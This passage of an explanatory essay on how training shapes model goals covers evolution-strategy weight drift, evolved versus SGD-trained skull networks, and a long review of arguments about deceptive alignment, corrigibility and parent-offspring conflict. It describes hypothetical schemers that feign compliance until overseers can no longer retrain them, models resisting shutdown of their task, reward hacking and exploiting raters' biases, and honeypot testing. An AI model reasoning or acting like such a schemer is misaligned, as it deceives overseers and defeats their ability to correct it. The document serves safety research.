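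After 500 steps on Countdown, the evolution strategy had moved the Qwen model's weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left roughly 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while the evolution strategy changed most of them. The evolution strategy's model also got worse at HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, ending about 10% below its best score. Its Countdown accuracy had nearly peaked by step 200, but its HellaSwag score kept falling after that. The GRPO model's HellaSwag score stayed stable.

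Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain the large movement as a random walk. If most directions in parameter space do not affect the reward, the squared distance from the starting weights after $T$ steps should be about

$$\|\theta_T - \theta_0\|^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2\, T\, d}{N}$$

In their main experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.00075, $N$ was 30 and the model had about four billion parameters. The formula predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 steps, and they measured 87.3, compared with 1.0 for GRPO. After three more tasks of 100 steps each, it predicts 173, and they measured 173.0. The formula doesn't depend on the tasks, so almost all of the movement was unrelated to learning them.

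Hoy and colleagues also tested models with weights on the straight line between the two methods' final weights. Accuracy did not drop sharply anywhere along that line, even though the two methods had moved the weights in nearly perpendicular directions. No barrier therefore separates the two solutions on the trained task. The evolution strategy's model combines a small useful change in the weights with a large random one that barely affects performance on the task.

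### Does drift cause forgetting?

Changes that do not affect the trained task can still damage other abilities. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn, 300 steps of the evolution strategy per task gave the best accuracy on single tasks but clearly harmed performance on earlier tasks. With 100 steps per task, which they describe as comparatively stable, average accuracy on Countdown, the first task, still fell from 74.5% to 64.9% by the end of the sequence. In a Llama model, it fell from 37.4% to 20.3%. GRPO caused no such loss in either model.

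The results on more general tests were mixed. Over the whole sequence, the evolution strategy lost 3.7 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while GRPO gained 0.8. On an instruction-following test, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that drift necessarily causes forgetting. In its experiments, the evolution strategy moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but the models largely kept their abilities on tasks outside the training set. Resetting the smallest 78% to 93% of the weight changes to zero, depending on the model, left accuracy on the trained task broadly stable. This fits the random-walk explanation, since most of the changes were not helping.

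Ba and colleagues suggest that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted its 200 training examples, but their own experiments used different tasks and so do not test this directly. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task and reported no overfitting in their single-task runs, but still saw forgetting when they trained on several tasks in turn. The number of steps may explain some of the disagreement, since the random walk continues after the model has stopped improving. Ba and colleagues also warn that an evolution strategy may not preserve abilities consistently when a model learns one task after another.

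The random-walk formula suggests that stopping early or taking smaller steps would limit the drift, and that using four times as many copies would halve the distance. The evolution strategy would have needed about 230,000 copies per step, instead of 30, to stay as close to the starting weights as GRPO did in Hoy and colleagues' first task. Sarkar and colleagues have used over a million, though for training a language model from scratch. They made this practical by building each perturbation from two thin tables of numbers, which lets the copies share most of their computation.

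Learning a task well requires far fewer copies. Ba and colleagues trained models on school mathematics with 8 to 64 copies. Using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered the final reward by 0.035 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 3 billion. However, the formula predicts that squared drift grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the number of copies a large model needs to learn the task may still be too small to protect its other abilities.

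The noise scale $\sigma$ also needs tuning. According to Ba and colleagues, an evolution strategy can get stuck near a poor solution if $\sigma$ is too small, and training can collapse if $\sigma$ is too large. They also got higher rewards by rescaling the scores at each step to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

### Variety and reward hacking

Models with similar accuracy can differ in the range of answers they produce. Ba and colleagues measured how often a model answered a question correctly at least once in 32 attempts. On a set of difficult science questions, a Llama model did so for 90.4% of questions before fine-tuning, 88.4% after GRPO and 95.5% after the evolution strategy. However, GRPO gave the highest accuracy on a single attempt, at 26.9% compared with 25.1% for the evolution strategy. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on answers that already succeed, which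 can make other correct answers too rare to sample.

Qiu and colleagues also compared reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless training included a penalty, while models trained with the evolution strategy kept behaving reasonably. They argue that hacking is harder when many perturbed versions of a model have to score well. This should help against exploits that depend on precise weights, but not much against exploits that still score well when the weights are perturbed, which might include a general habit of telling graders what they want to hear.

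### One skull, two networks

Even networks with the same outputs can differ inside. On the website Picbreeder, users bred pictures, each produced by a small network that took the position of a pixel and output its colour. The site displayed 15 pictures at a time, and users picked the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. The NEAT algorithm then mutated the networks, sometimes adding new units and connections. Users had no set target, and one lineage eventually produced a picture of a skull.

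Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, converted this network into a standard layered form with the same outputs. They then used SGD to train a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical. Each unit responds to every pixel position, so its activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, most of these pictures were symmetrical from the early layers onwards, and some units corresponded to features such as the eyes or mouth. In the SGD network, they were an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in the output.

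Changing one weight in the evolved network opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the SGD network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture without any clear meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's internal organisation a fractured entangled representation, because it splits single concepts into separate pieces and mixes unrelated ones together. They call the evolved network's a unified factored representation.

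The comparison suggests that the two networks would respond differently to further changes in their weights, including further training. It does not show that one generalises better to new pixels, because both give nearly the same colour for every pixel. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem, but their evidence is indirect. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, which could mean that its internal organisation had improved or only that it had seen more examples.

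### Evolution, human taste or wiring?

The two skull networks differed in more than their search method. People guided the NEAT search without a fixed goal, while SGD had to match a finished picture. NEAT also started with small networks and added parts gradually, while SGD trained a large network from the start. Any of these differences could explain the result.

Evolutionary search alone does not seem to be enough to produce networks with an orderly structure. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm, to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals, which suggests a less orderly structure. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, probably because people like symmetrical pictures,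 and later generations could build on that symmetry. The orderly structure of the originals may therefore come from the users' taste and the order in which features appeared.

A network's wiring also affects which solution gradient descent finds. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept an evolved network's sparse connections, randomised their weights and trained them with a gradient-based optimiser. Some units became symmetrical, though the network never became as orderly as the original. They also developed a method that repeatedly removes units whose activity closely resembles another's and then retrains the network. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features more regular. Three standard pruning methods left the same number of weights but did not make the features more regular.

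To measure order, Do and colleagues changed one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass this test. It rose with better optimisers and peaked at a number of layers that differed from picture to picture. A weight that has almost no effect on the picture also passes, so the score may partly measure robustness rather than a clean division into meaningful parts.

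Gradient descent can also produce more regular features without evolved wiring. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to draw a butterfly and a second to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity. The first network also had to keep its activity easy to reconstruct. Its features became visibly more regular than those of a network trained only to draw the butterfly, even though both drawing networks had a fixed target.

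Sheppard and colleagues also tested the method on modular division, where success on new cases is easier to measure. With weight decay, a typical transformer generalised in about one-twelfth as many steps when they added the second network. This is some evidence that regular features help learning, but the result comes from a small arithmetic task, and the comparison of the butterfly networks relies on visual judgement.

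These follow-ups suggest that the difference between the two skull networks is not due only to the use of evolution rather than gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues note that there is no established way to run SGD as an open-ended search like Picbreeder, so the effect of human selection is still hard to separate from that of evolution.

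## Does a preference for simple solutions favour deference?

A preference for simple solutions would help overseers if deference were the simplest way to do well in training. Researchers disagree about whether it is, and some expect the preference to favour models that only pretend to defer.

### Three models with the same record

Suppose a firm trains a model to keep a warehouse well stocked, and the model does this perfectly. The model might aim at a well-stocked warehouse for its own sake. It might aim at whatever the firm wants, which at present is a well-stocked warehouse. Or it might aim at something unrelated, such as having many copies of itself running, and keep the warehouse stocked only because the firm would otherwise retrain the model.

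Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) calls these models internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned. They behave alike in training but may differ if the firm decides to close the warehouse.

| Type | Aim | Response to the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | A well-stocked warehouse | May resist, unless it shares the firm's other aims too |
| Corrigibly aligned | Whatever the firm wants | Helps to close it |
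| Deceptively aligned | Something else | Helps for as long as resistance would not pay |

The table has no row for the reward-seeker, which aims at high ratings. Hubinger thinks this type unlikely, partly because training can include cases where the highest-rated behaviour differs from the intended behaviour. That is optimistic, since an overseer can only build such cases where they already know the right answer. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on the same question, does include reward-seekers. It calls a model a "schemer" if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, which is roughly what Hubinger means by deceptively aligned.

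### If the path matters

Hubinger makes his case twice, once for high path dependence and once for low. Both versions assume training so varied and demanding that a model can succeed only by fully understanding what its overseers want. The version for high path dependence then goes as follows:

1. Early training gives the model rough goals that usually coincide with the intended one, such as moving right in a game where the coin is always on the right.
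2. Better goals and better knowledge of the world both bring diminishing returns, so gradient descent improves the two together.
3. The model therefore learns about its own training, and what its overseers want from it, while its goals are still imperfect.
4. From then on, any change that makes the model act on this knowledge will improve its score.
5. Gradient descent will make whichever such change is easiest.

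Internal alignment would require the model to have perfect goals before it learns about its training. Hubinger considers this very unlikely unless the intended goal is simple, as it may be when a model only has to predict text.

Corrigible alignment requires gradient descent to replace the rough goals with a pointer, meaning a reference to the model's existing concept of what the overseers want. This pointer can be slightly wrong in many ways. For example, the model might obey Bob, the head of the company, or whoever sits in a certain chair. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that takes the first thing it sees for its mother, which fails if a human raises it. Each mistake lowers performance somewhere in training, so he expects a long series of corrections.

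Deceptive alignment needs no pointer. Gradient descent keeps the rough goal and extends it in time, from collecting gold coins in this episode to collecting them for ever. A model that plans well can then work out that it will get the most coins by pleasing its overseers until they can no longer change it. It immediately uses everything it knows about their wishes to please them. Its score also stops depending on which long-term goal it has, so further training puts little pressure on that goal to change.

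Carlsmith doubts several of these steps. He does not see why gradient descent would have to go through a series of imperfect pointers instead of moving straight to a correct one. Extending the goal may also be harder than it looks. No training signal can depend on what happens after an episode ends, and a model that gives up reward now for coins later scores worse, unless it has also worked out that it should play along with training. If small extensions bring no benefit, gradient descent will not make them. He thinks this would defeat the argument, but he isn't willing to rely on it.

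He also considers which suitable goal is nearest to the one the model already has. Rewards have shaped that goal, so some directly rewarded goal is probably close by. But a great many long-term goals would lead to scheming. If a town has ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones, the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese, even if no particular Chinese restaurant is especially near. This reasoning is weaker if the Chinese restaurants are all in one distant district. Schemers' goals may be clustered in the same way, because they all require extending the model's goal further into the future.

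The argument also assumes that gradient descent can replace a model's goal without changing the rest of the model. Carlsmith gives a human example of why this may be wrong. An animal-rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to give the wages to charity will probably do it worse than someone who loves the work, because compassion affects what he notices and how he handles the animals. If a model's goals are similarly tied to its habits and skills, turning it into a schemer means rebuilding much of it. Carlsmith still finds the argument fairly worrying. Hubinger accepts that real models will be messier than his three types and that he compared only one path to each type.

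### Short programs and fast programs

If path dependence is low, every training run ends at much the same solution, and only the properties of the finished model matter. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, partly because Mingard and colleagues had found agreement between SGD and random sampling. Later comparisons, in which gradient descent did better than random sampling, weaken that support.

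Hubinger describes a model as a combination of world knowledge, a planning procedure and a goal. All three types of model need the same knowledge and planning ability, so their descriptions differ in length only because of the goal. An internally aligned model has to contain the whole intended goal, and a corrigibly aligned one needs a pointer to that goal that is always right. A deceptively aligned one can have the simplest possible long-term goal.

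As an invented example, suppose these descriptions take 1,000, 100 and 20 bits. If each extra bit halves a solution's probability, the deceptive model is $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$, times as likely as the corrigible one. A more complicated intended goal lengthens the first description, and probably the second, but not the third.

A preference for fast programs, by contrast, works against deceptive alignment. A short program can be very slow. For example, one of the shortest instructions for sorting a pack of cards is "shuffle until the cards are in order", but with only ten cards this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. A quicker method takes longer to write down. A deceptively aligned model is slow because it has to work out that pleasing its overseers serves its own goal before it can start the task.

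How much this counts against deception depends on how one weighs running time against program length. Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. With logarithms to base 2, computing for 10% longer adds only 0.14 bits, which is negligible compared with a saving of 80 bits. But most networks do a fixed amount of computation for each output, so any computation they use for scheming is unavailable for the task.

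*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) builds on this point. It argues that people overrate short programs because human programmers write them, and that programmers can do so because they have plenty of computer time. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation with a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory, and may well produce a bundle of rules of thumb with no explicit search for ways to reach a goal. A reply below the essay appeals instead to volume, which gives simple behaviours an advantage from a random start whatever the search does. The evidence from ReLU networks fits the essay better, since their bias towards simplicity is closer to a bias towards smoothness than towards short programs.

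Hubinger does not expect a preference for speed to solve the problem. He cites a translation experiment in which models just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new text, and infers that developers who want good generalisation will move away from fast, small solutions. This inference is shaky because a smaller model has fewer parameters and also does less computation, and the experiment does not separate the two. Carlsmith reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks the loss of speed probably outweighs the reduction in length, and that it matters most early in training, when a weak model has little capacity for extra reasoning. Neither has a measurement of either quantity.

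### Counting goals

The counting argument is meant to work without any theory of which solutions gradient descent tends to find. In Carlsmith's version, a model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If it is rewarded for getting gold coins, it must value the coins, the reward, or something that almost always accompanies them. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness, provided it cares about the distant future and expects that behaving well in training will protect its goal. On this argument, more of the models that do well are schemers than non-schemers, so we should expect training to produce a schemer.

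Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so $19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000-992}$ functions fit the training cases. Almost all of these functions fail on new problems, yet trained networks do generalise. Wu and colleagues showed that networks can also represent functions that generalise badly, by deliberately misleading digit classifiers during training.

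They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, under which people give every possibility equal probability when they know of no reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from the whole disc. "A random line" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how to draw it, and "a random goal" has the same problem.

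Defenders of the counting argument reply that one should count parameter settings rather than functions. This answers the objection based on addition, because memorising 992 sums fixes many parameters, while a general method of adding fixes fewer and leaves the rest free. More settings therefore produce the general method, and the count correctly favours it. Steven Byrnes, in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, describes counting and simplicity as two sides of the same coin. A specification that leaves the goal blank is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and whatever bits happen to fill the blank become the goal.

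Counting settings also shows what the dispute turns on. Suppose that aiming at what the overseers want fixes $g$ bits that a schemer can leave to chance, and that scheming fixes $s$ bits that an honest model can leave to chance, for long-term planning and for recognising a safe moment to stop complying. The number of schemers for each honest model is then

$$2^{\,g-s}$$

When $g = 20$, schemers are about a million times as common as honest models if $s = 0$, but honest models are about a thousand times as common as schemers if $s = 30$. Byrnes in effect sets $s$ near zero because he is discussing very capable AI, which would need to plan and understand its situation anyway. He accepts that the argument is weak for systems that cannot scheme. The agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin could not scheme, and moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes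 was enough to correct it.

Belrose and Pope would reject the question of what $g$ is, because they regard an AI's goal as only a summary of its behaviour. They also think that what is known about networks counts against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions that change slowly with their input, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly on subtle evidence that it is no longer under control. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That seems too confident, because smoothness in a network's raw inputs is weak evidence about policies built on its internal concepts, and a schemer could keep the same aim while its circumstances change.

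Carlsmith does not rely on the strict form of the argument. People can build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars, because they do not arrange the parts at random. Even if schemers' goals outnumbered the others by $2^{100}$ to one, a process that halved the remaining possibilities at each step would need only 100 steps to overcome that ratio, and a large training run may have a million. But these steps can select against schemers only if something makes schemers score worse, and by assumption they behave perfectly in training. The main candidate for such a disadvantage is the extra reasoning they have to do.

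He therefore prefers what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so without a good account of why training would avoid them, we should give scheming substantial probability. He admits that this is unprincipled. If nobody knows what kind of food Bob likes, the number of Chinese restaurants in his town is some guide to where he ate, but a poor one. Belrose and Pope object that the same hazy reasoning would have led people to expect overfitting. It would have, and that might have been a reasonable guess before the evidence came in. The success of neural networks shows that their training has strong preferences, and once those preferences are known, a count that ignores them is of little use. We do not yet know what preferences training has among aims, as opposed to image labels or sums.

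*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a similar middle position, and its writer gives an example from biology in the discussion below it. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Evolution nevertheless produces legs readily, because selection favours them. Counting cannot settle how hard it is to set up a process that favours safe aims as strongly.

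### What a goal costs a model that knows a lot

The length of description a goal needs depends on what the model already knows. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict large amounts of human text, then train it to follow instructions. By the second stage, it has concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, which even a schemer would need to please its overseers.

Carlsmith estimates how few parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. If a model with a trillion parameters devotes 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters. A schemer that lacked the concept of honesty would save one millionth of the model's capacity. But a schemer needs that concept too, so it could save parameters only in the pointer that picks out a concept as its goal. Representing wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent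 beauty, may take more parameters than representing pleasure, but it is not obvious that pointing at it does. Even if a model had $2^{50}$ concepts, 50 bits would be enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the pointer would use one twenty-billionth of the model's parameters.

Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on why simplicity matters. Carlsmith mostly has in mind that a simpler goal frees parameters for other work, and 50 spare parameters in a trillion would make no noticeable difference. If instead each extra bit halves the probability of a solution, as in Solomonoff's prior, 50 extra bits make a solution about $10^{15}$ times less likely. He does not assume that SGD works this way. Hubinger also says that the size of the gap is critical and unknown. He thinks developers might make up a disadvantage of 10 bits fairly easily, but that one of 10,000 bits could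 require a completely different way of training.

A very strong preference for simplicity would also have odd consequences. Carlsmith points out that it should produce schemers with the simplest long-term goal available, perhaps maximising hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. It could undermine the motive for scheming as well. A model schemes to protect its goal, but complying wouldn't protect that goal if training kept replacing goals with simpler ones however well the model behaved.

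Pretraining also affects the argument from path dependence. That argument assumes a model acquires crude goals before it learns what its overseers want, but a pretrained language model has the relevant human concepts before it forms goals. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, thinks this makes human concepts more likely to shape what a model aims at, and contrasts it with natural selection, which could not make humans aim for genetic fitness because early humans had no concept of it. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, also assumes that developers will keep pretraining models and then training them to follow directions within ethical limits. If a model already has the concept of following directions when its goals begin to form, following them can easily become one of those goals.

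None of this guarantees deference, since a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it. The pretraining text that explains helpfulness also explains machine learning, tests and the habits of people who give ratings. Pretraining therefore makes "do what the overseer asks" a simpler solution, but it does the same for "do what the overseer will rate highly".

### Is deference a broad target?

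Paul Christiano argued in a 2017 essay that corrigibility is a broad target. An AI system that only roughly understands what its overseer wants will still understand that the overseer wants to be able to correct it. If it acts on this, the overseer can find and repair its other faults, and it becomes more corrigible over time. If a system is initially wrong about 10% of its overseer's wishes, and each round of correction halves the remaining errors, it will be wrong about roughly 0.3% of them after five rounds. On this view, developers' first attempt only has to be close enough for correction to work.

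Carlsmith similarly argues that instruction-following leaves room for error in an AI's values. An AI that people trusted to shape the whole future without correction would need almost exactly the right values, whereas one that follows instructions has to reject opportunities to go rogue and can do so for rather alien reasons. Image classifiers also differ from people in strange ways, yet many are reliable enough to use. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs with alien reasons for behaving well when they are more intelligent than people.

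Other researchers reply that corrigibility has no short description. "Do what the overseer asks" is short, but it doesn't specify who counts as the overseer, what happens when two overseers disagree, whether a hasty remark is an instruction, or how far the system may influence what people ask for. They think being good at pursuing goals does have a short description, so a search that favours short descriptions will easily find capable systems but seldom corrigible ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI safety, describes a corrigible AI in a passage that Carlsmith quotes as one that "doesn't want exactly what we want, and yet somehow fails to kill us". He thinks corrigibility also conflicts with goal-directed reasoning, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can switch the system off.

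Christiano uses "broad" mainly to describe how far off a system can start and still improve under correction. These two positions would contradict each other if "broad" meant a large share of parameter space, since a behaviour that fills one part in $2^k$ of the space takes about $k$ bits to specify. Deference could be rare among random parameter settings and still be easy to keep once training has come near it.

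Carlsmith notes that people use "corrigible" both for any powerful AI that is safe despite imperfect values and for one that submits to being shut down or altered. An agent can fit the first meaning without fitting the second. Most humans, for example, would resist being killed or brainwashed, but are not trying to wipe out everyone else. Accepting a shutdown command is probably much simpler to specify than never manipulating the person who might give it. The length of a description of deference therefore depends on how much deference it requires, and a pretrained model may already have much of that description in the form of ordinary human ideas about instructions and authority.

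Christiano's argument holds only if the overseer can recognise the remaining errors and the system's willingness to accept correction survives its training on everything else.

### Learning the overseer's mistakes

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky pointed out that people who rate an AI's work make regular, predictable errors. A model that fits their ratings perfectly has therefore learned something other than what they wanted. The intended rule fits the ratings worse than a rule that reproduces the errors, as with the labelling mistakes in the diamond example, so simplicity alone no longer decides between them.

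The trade-off can be calculated. Suppose raters label 10,000 answers as good or bad, and get 2% of them wrong because they are too easily impressed by a confident tone. The intended rule explains the other 98%, and the 200 exceptions have to be listed separately. For $N$ ratings with an error rate of $e$, the list takes about

$$N\left[\,e\log_2\tfrac{1}{e} + (1-e)\log_2\tfrac{1}{1-e}\,\right]$$

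bits, which is about 1,400 here. A rule that predicts the raters, weakness included, needs no list. It gives the shorter overall account of the data if describing the weakness takes fewer than 1,400 extra bits. With only 100 ratings the limit would be 14 bits, so the intended rule might still win. This is the same competition between fit and simplicity as in singular learning theory, and more data again favours fit.

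Better checking reduces the incentive but does not remove it. If the raters in this example were wrong only 0.1% of the time, including a description of their weakness would still shorten the total description, as long as it took fewer than about 110 bits. A pretrained model probably needs very few extra bits, because its training data already contained a great deal about what impresses people. Purely random errors would not create this incentive, since no rule can predict them.

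The problem is small where people can check an answer almost without error, as with a formal proof or some programs, and worst where raters are unsure what they want. Deference may be one of the worst cases, because specialists do not agree on what corrigibility involves. Raters would reward behaviour that looks corrigible to them, and they would be least likely to notice the faults that come from their own misunderstanding. Optimists about Christiano's broad target think that a partly corrigible system would behave well enough in a laboratory for people to test and repair it. Pessimists think that repairs guided by the same mistaken judgement would leave the important faults in place.

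### Which premises could experiments test?

Some of these arguments depend on quantities that researchers could measure in small models:

- **The order of learning.** Saved copies of a model from different stages of training could show whether it understands how it is being trained before its aims settle, as the argument from path dependence requires. Repeating the run with other seeds would show whether the aims depend on the path.
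- **The cost of extending a goal.** Researchers could train a model to pursue something within short episodes, then compare how many steps it takes to make it pursue the same thing over longer periods and to make it follow a named person's wishes instead.
- **The cost of a pointer.** If complicated concepts are harder to aim at than simple ones, teaching a pretrained model to pursue wabi-sabi should take more examples than teaching it to pursue pleasure.
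- **The cost in speed.** A model trained on purpose to comply for the sake of another aim should do worse than an honest one when both have very little computation to spare.
- **The pull of errors.** Researchers could plant a known bias in a set of ratings, vary how common and how regular it is, and find the point at which models start to reproduce it.

A deliberately built schemer may differ from one that arises by itself, so such results would limit how large the disadvantages of scheming could be without showing how often training produces schemers despite them. Hubinger suggests looking for natural cases with honeypots, staged opportunities to misbehave. He expects them to catch some early deceptive models but to stop working as models learn to recognise them. Retraining a model that fails a honeypot test might only make it more cautious about when to defect. Because a more cautious schemer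 and a reformed one would both pass the next test, he thinks researchers will need to examine models' internal workings as well as their behaviour.

Other premises cannot be tested by any experiment. No one could measure what proportion of all possible goals lead to scheming, because there is no agreed way to count goals. Hubinger starts by assuming that training is thorough enough to make a model understand everything its overseers want, a limit that real training can only approach.

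## Have natural selection or breeding produced deference?

Animals offer a partial test of these arguments, because natural selection and breeders have both had many generations in which to produce creatures that defer. Deference here means obeying against one's own wishes. People tend to group obedience to parents with learning from them and looking after them in old age, and treat it all as respect, but learning and care don't require deference. A boy who copies the way his mother ties a knot has no wish to tie it differently, and a woman who nurses her elderly father may still overrule him by taking away his car keys.

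### How far the interests of parents and offspring diverge

In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers explained why natural selection should not make offspring fully obedient. Haig (2014), in *Troubled sleep*, gives a short version of the argument. Suppose a parent does something for one offspring, such as feeding it for another week, that raises this offspring's expected reproduction by $B$ and lowers a sibling's by $C$. A gene in the parent is equally likely to be in either offspring, so a gene that makes parents do this spreads only if $B$ is greater than $C$. A gene in the favoured offspring is certain to benefit, but has only a probability $r$ of also being in the sibling that pays. A gene that makes offspring demand the extra feeding therefore spreads if $B$ is greater than $rC$. Parent and offspring disagree when

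$$r < \frac{B}{C} < 1$$

For full siblings $r$ is 1/2, so the offspring has a net gain as long as $C$ is below $2B$. For example, if $B$ is 1 and $C$ is 1.5, the parent has a net loss of 0.5, while the offspring gains 1 and loses 0.75, a net gain of 0.25. For siblings with different fathers $r$ is 1/4, and the offspring has a net gain as long as $C$ is below $4B$.

The interests of parent and offspring agree much of the time. Suppose that each week of milk takes 1 unit of benefit from a future full sibling, and that the benefit to the baby starts at 3 units a week and falls by 0.1 every week. The mother does best to stop after 20 weeks, when the benefit has fallen to 1, and the baby does best if she stops after 25, when it has fallen to 0.5. Both therefore gain from continuing before week 20 and from stopping after week 25. *Parent–offspring conflict and the genetic trade-offs shaping parental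 investment* (Kölliker et al., 2015) shows the same gap on a curve of diminishing returns. The parent does best when one more unit for the present offspring takes one unit from the others, and the offspring does best when it takes two.

Trivers applied this reasoning to instructions as well as food. A child who listens to a parent's warning about snakes is more likely to survive. But a parent who tells a child to give up more for a sister may be asking for more generosity than is good for the child's own genes. Trivers therefore expected selection to make offspring accept some parental teaching and resist the rest.

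*Parent offspring conflict and manipulation* describes a rival view from the same year. The biologist Richard Alexander argued that parents would win these conflicts, because an offspring that took too much would later have offspring that inherited the habit and took too much from one another. But the calculation above already includes this loss. If one parent carries a single copy of a rare gene for taking too much, each of its offspring has an even chance of inheriting it. With two offspring, a carrier gains $B$ by taking too much and loses $C$ half the time because its sibling does the same, so it has a net gain whenever $C$ is less than $2B$. The gene then spreads, even if the family raises fewer young.

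The outcome of parent-offspring conflict depends on more than genetics, since parents usually control the food but offspring know better how hungry they are. Godfray (1995), in *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict*, reported widespread dissatisfaction that the theory made few testable predictions. According to *Parent–offspring conflict and its outcome under uni-and biparental care* (2022), few studies have found the conflict in nature, and researchers usually don't know whether the outcome is closer to the parent's optimum or the offspring's.

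Haig's own example is babies who wake at night to feed. Frequent night feeding delays the mother's next pregnancy, which can protect the baby. In rural Senegal, 16% of children died in their second year if a sibling was born during that year, compared with 4% otherwise. Mothers could still leave more descendants by having children closer together, so selection may have favoured babies who wake more often than suits their mothers.

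Two genetic disorders provide some support. Babies who lack the father's copy of a certain group of genes suck weakly and sleep a lot, while babies who lack the mother's copy wake often. This fits the theory, because a father's genes are less likely than the mother's to be in her later children. But both disorders affect development in many ways, so the changes in sleep could be side effects.

### What children copy and whom they believe

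Human children are unusually ready to learn from adults. In 2005 the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box, using some steps that were useless. When the box was opaque, both groups copied every step. When it was transparent and the useless steps visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, but the children went on copying them.

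Children are more selective about what they believe. In 2004 Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris had three- and four-year-olds watch two adults name familiar objects, one correctly and one wrongly. The adults then gave different names for an unfamiliar object, and children who had noticed which adult was right earlier tended to believe that adult. Kathleen Corriveau and Harris later compared a teacher the children knew with a stranger. After the teacher made mistakes, three-year-olds still preferred her, while four- and five-year-olds trusted her less.

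Trivers would have predicted some selectivity, but a child who only wanted to learn the right names would behave the same way. None of these experiments asked children to act against their own wishes, so they are evidence about learning rather than deference. They also suggest that children's trust depends partly on adults knowing more than they do, so a child who comes to know more than a teacher has less reason to believe her.

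### Looking after old parents

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but the young care for their parents in only a few species. Even among primates, this is not universal. They attribute human care for parents to particular features of our ancestry: children took many years and much effort to raise, people lived in groups, grown children could help with younger ones, and old people could mind grandchildren and pass on knowledge. They think it unlikely that any of this will be true of AI, so they reject the hope that advanced AI will treat humanity well because it sees us as its parents.

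The theory of kin selection broadly supports them. A given gene in an animal has a one-half chance of being in its offspring, and the same chance of being in a full sibling. Helping a mother raise two extra full siblings is therefore worth as much, genetically, as raising two offspring. With half-siblings it takes four. Once the mother has stopped breeding, selection favours looking after her only if she still helps other relatives.

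Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about rarity seems to hold only for care of parents who no longer breed, though they give no count of species. Helping a parent who still breeds has evolved many times. Worker honeybees feed the queen, who is usually their mother, and young Florida scrub jays often stay at home to help their parents raise the next brood. Humans even nurse parents who are too frail to help anyone. Kin selection does not directly explain this, but lasting affection, custom or concern for reputation might.

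The argument rules out only kin selection as a way for an AI to come to care about people. Developers can instead reward the behaviour they want. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider whether an AI that learns from human writing might pick up human preferences, and expect its preferences to resemble human ones only in a strange and complicated way. An AI that did care about its makers might still override their wishes, for example by keeping them alive against their will, or by giving the last generation a comfortable life while preventing it from having children.

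### Breeding foxes for tameness

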